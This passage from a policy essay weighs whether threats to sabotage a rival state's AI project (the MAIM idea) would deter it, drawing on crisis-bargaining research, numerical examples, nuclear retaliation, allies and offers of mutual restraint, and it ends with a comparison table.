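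Large stakes also increase what the rival could gain by continuing. MIRI argues that the prospect of dominating the world, or of preventing someone else from doing so, could outweigh any damage to an AI project. In the example, the rival would continue a project worth 100 whenever a strike is less than 95 percent likely to succeed. The threatening state could then deter the rival only by threatening damage greater than 5, which in practice means threatening targets unrelated to AI. MIRI considers this much more dangerous than a threat confined to the project.

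But a rival may also see risks in its own success. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) models two states that each choose between racing and pausing. The model includes the winner's advantage, the cost of an AI that nobody controls, and the possibility of a "safe loss", in which the other state wins but the loser remains safe. To continue the invented example, suppose the rival sees a 30 percent chance of losing control of its AI, at a cost of 20, and a 70 percent chance of gaining 10. The project is then worth only 1 to the rival. With q at 0.8, the dividing line falls from a 77 percent chance of a strike to about 17 percent. Persuading a rival that its project is dangerous could therefore do more to deter it than improving the means of attack.

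In the crisis evidence, Fearon's argument about stakes conflicts with Danilovic's results on regional interests. If her results apply to AI, high stakes would help the threatening state at every stage. But she could measure regional interests from the outside, and nobody has a comparable measure of how much a government fears a rival's AI.

### Retaliation and nuclear weapons

Wildeford and Delaney think the biggest problem for MAIM is that the rival could deter the strike. They cite the 2018 American nuclear policy review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese government considering sabotage of an American project would have to weigh domination by the United States against the chance of nuclear war.

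The United States could make that threat clearer. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks a national strategy for deterring attacks on American AI tenth in importance among its proposals and calls the lack of one a significant gap. It suggests making credible commitments to responses such as economic sanctions, and setting them out in a detailed classified policy and a vaguer public statement. Each commitment would make a rival's MAIM threat against the United States less credible.

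A threatening state could try to avoid retaliation by hiding its responsibility for an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't depend on the rival knowing who attacked, because the risk of sabotage deters whatever its source. They are right about the damage an attack does, but the rival can't learn from an anonymous attack whether a particular government keeps its word or what that government wants. If the attack is hard to distinguish from an accident, the rival may not even learn that it has crossed a line.

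Researchers disagree about whether losing an AI race would leave a state able to retaliate at all. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares an AGI race with a nuclear standoff. In the nuclear case, a first strike is worthwhile only if its prize is larger than

(I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage if it doesn't, and I is a loss the attacker suffers either way. If I is 1 and D is 100, the prize has to exceed about 12 to justify a strike when π is 90 percent, but 910 when π is 10 percent. Secure nuclear forces keep π low, which makes waiting safe. The paper argues that nothing similar protects the loser of an AGI race, because the winner would dominate it in every field. If so, waiting would be dangerous, and each side would have a reason to act first.

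Fearon reaches a different conclusion in a chapter for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues 2025). He doesn't expect AGI to make possible a reliable disarming strike against a well-prepared nuclear power or a perfect defense against one. Nobody could test such a complex attack under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, vary its behavior or keep its systems off networks. On this view, a nuclear power that lost the AI race would still be too dangerous to invade.

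If Fearon is right, the loser of the AI race has less to fear, and the winner less to gain, than MAIM assumes. The loser would then have less reason to risk a war by striking first, so threats would be less believable but also less necessary. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, likewise sees a good deal of hype in claims about AI and deterrence, and gives MAIM as an example.

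Leaders' beliefs may matter more than who is right. In the same volume as Fearon, Karl Mueller argues that a government could attack because it feared a disarming strike, even if such a strike were technically impossible. The historical data are almost no help here, since only one of the 58 crises clearly involved a challenger and a defender that both had nuclear weapons.

### A long record on other issues

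No major power has struck another's AI project or publicly backed down from a threat to do so, so governments have to judge each other's resolve from other disputes. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that led to little, and he thinks the United States could mistake a serious Chinese threat for another of these.

The United States has bombed Iran's nuclear facilities, and Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to that policy. The bombing is stronger evidence that the United States would attack a weaker state without nuclear weapons than that it would attack China, whose nuclear program it chose not to attack in the 1960s.

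Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's results on territorial disputes suggest that reputations carry over only partly from one issue to another. A government's conduct over islands or tariffs may therefore reveal little about what it would do over AI. It may reveal more about general matters, such as how the government treats its own public threats.

The United States and China have also had several crises with each other since 1950. Counterthreats between states with such a history were less successful than those in first encounters. But most of the 58 crises were about territory, and a second dispute over the same border resembles the first much more than a crisis over AI would resemble the earlier ones over Korea or Taiwan.

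A threatening state could try to build a record during the dispute by starting with small measures and increasing them. Delaney thinks this would show that the state was serious. Sechser's finding that compellent threats worked more often after military demonstrations gives this some support. But a rival that survives several small attacks might conclude that the threatening state will never go further. Something similar happened in the tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, where sabotage became a routine burden on development.

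Announcing a line also exposes a state to political damage if the rival crosses it and the state does nothing. The vagueness of AI progress increases this risk, because domestic critics and foreign governments could accuse the state of backing down even if its own experts thought the rival had not crossed the line.

### Allies and host states

A state threatening a rival's AI project usually isn't protecting another state, so the findings on alliances from past crises don't apply directly. Alliances could still matter, because some data centers are in third countries.

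If China threatened an American-owned data center in the Gulf, for example, the United States would have to decide whether to defend the host country. The United States would be practicing extended deterrence, with China as the challenger in the old sense and the host as the protégé. American retaliation would probably be less certain than after an attack on American soil. A rival that builds abroad may therefore make its project easier to threaten, unless it firmly commits to defending the host.

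Leeds found that defensive treaties reduce disputes, which suggests that such a commitment could help. Gartzke and Kagotani found fewer challenges where an ally had more American military strength on its own territory, so hosts with American bases might be better protected. But neither study covered attacks meant to stop a technology, and Iran struck data centers in the Emirates and Bahrain despite the American military presence in the region.

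A threatening state's own allies could also restrain it, because the rival might retaliate against them too. But Hendrycks and Khoja expect even a developer's allies to worry about an intelligence recursion, since an AI that escaped control would endanger them as well. A state trying to stop the recursion might therefore face less opposition than in a territorial dispute.

More than one state could make the threat. If two states were each 50 percent likely to strike, independently of each other, the chance of at least one strike would be 75 percent, close to the 77 percent needed in the first example. But each might leave the other to take the risk of striking, and the rival would have to satisfy both before it could feel safe. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to resort to sabotage, because it has little hope of competing in AI. An agreement between Washington and Beijing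 would not remove that motive.

### What the threatening state could offer

If Huth's results on tit-for-tat and firm-but-flexible conduct apply to AI, they suggest that a state making a threat would do better to limit its demand, respond proportionately and offer something in return.

Hendrycks and Khoja limit the demand to especially dangerous kinds of development. A rival could comply by stopping short of an intelligence recursion and still build AI for medicine or business. The firm-but-flexible diplomacy Huth describes similarly left opponents a way to comply.

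Proportion is harder to achieve. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for dominance through AI can count as an act of war, which would make sabotage a form of self-defense. But Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". A rival that sees its project as ordinary research will take even a small attack as the first use of force. Beardsley and colleagues also found that states reciprocated restraint less when they faced grave danger, so restraint might matter least in the kind of AI crisis MAIM describes.

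The most obvious offer is for the threatening state to limit its own AI. In the first example, stopping was worth zero to the rival. Suppose the threatening state keeps going and falling behind would cost the rival 10. Continuing could then both gain the rival 10 and spare it a loss of 10, so the project is in effect worth 20. With q at 0.8, the rival stops only if p is above 0.95. If the threatening state stops too, that threshold returns to 0.77. Delaney expects that a China worried enough to use sabotage would also accept limits on its own development, which would make it easier for the United States to agree.

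Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion by criticizing the view that racing is always the better choice. On that view, each state earns 3 if neither races, 4 if it races alone, 0 if only the other races and 2 if both do. They argue that the dangers of a race and doubts about total domination lower the payoff for racing alone to 3 and for both racing to 1. A state then loses nothing by holding back if the other does the same, but it still prefers to race if the other races, so a believable promise of restraint is valuable.

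The difficulty is making a promise that would still bind a state after it had won. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines costly signals that the United States could send to rivals tempted to attack preventively, including rules about other countries' sovereignty in the specifications of its AI models. Delaney considers a similar idea, an AI that would refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and would block attempts to build a replacement without that rule. He doubts that the United States would accept such a strict constraint, or that ordinary international pressure could hold it to a promise once it had overwhelming power. Earlier limits that the other side can verify seem more promising because they don't depend on the winner's goodwill.

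Mazarr would go further and have the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI progress. This would reassure both but give up the threat that MAIM depends on. Promising not to attack as long as the rival stays below an agreed limit would preserve the threat and give the rival a reason to comply, but both sides would again need to be able to see the limit.

The rival's leaders would also need a way to stop without humiliation. Wildeford and Delaney warn that Americans might see negotiations under a Chinese threat as giving in to blackmail. Delaney suggests that the United States could present a slowdown as a response to its own safety concerns. A private threat would make this easier, because the explanation would be hard to believe after a public ultimatum. Keeping the threat private need not prevent the common knowledge that MAIM requires, because the two governments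 can understand each other's limits without announcing them publicly.

The table compares the crisis evidence on each factor with how well it applies to AI.

| Factor | Equivalent for an AI project | Direction of the crisis evidence | Strength of the evidence | Fit with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local military balance | Ability to stop the project and keep it stopped | Helps, but a partial improvement may lead to war | Moderate | Partial, because projects can recover and disperse |
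| Stakes known in advance | Fear of domination or of uncontrolled AI | Should prevent challenges; mixed results once a crisis begins | Moderate before crises, weak during them | Partial, because governments may not share the fear |
| Nuclear weapons | Ability to retaliate for a strike | Nuclear-armed defenders succeeded more often | Very weak when both sides have them | Poor |
| Past conduct | Record in disputes over other issues | Backing down is followed by more challenges | Moderate | Poor, because there is no record on AI |
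| Alliances | Hosts of data centers and states exposed to retaliation | Defensive treaties may prevent disputes; allied defenders' threats may fail more often | Disputed | Poor, because there is usually no protégé |
| Crisis conduct | Limited demands, proportionate steps and mutual limits | Helps | Moderate, with an uncertain cause | Fairly good, but untested |
| Clear trigger | A visible red line | Unknown, because the data require observable threats | None | No historical comparison |
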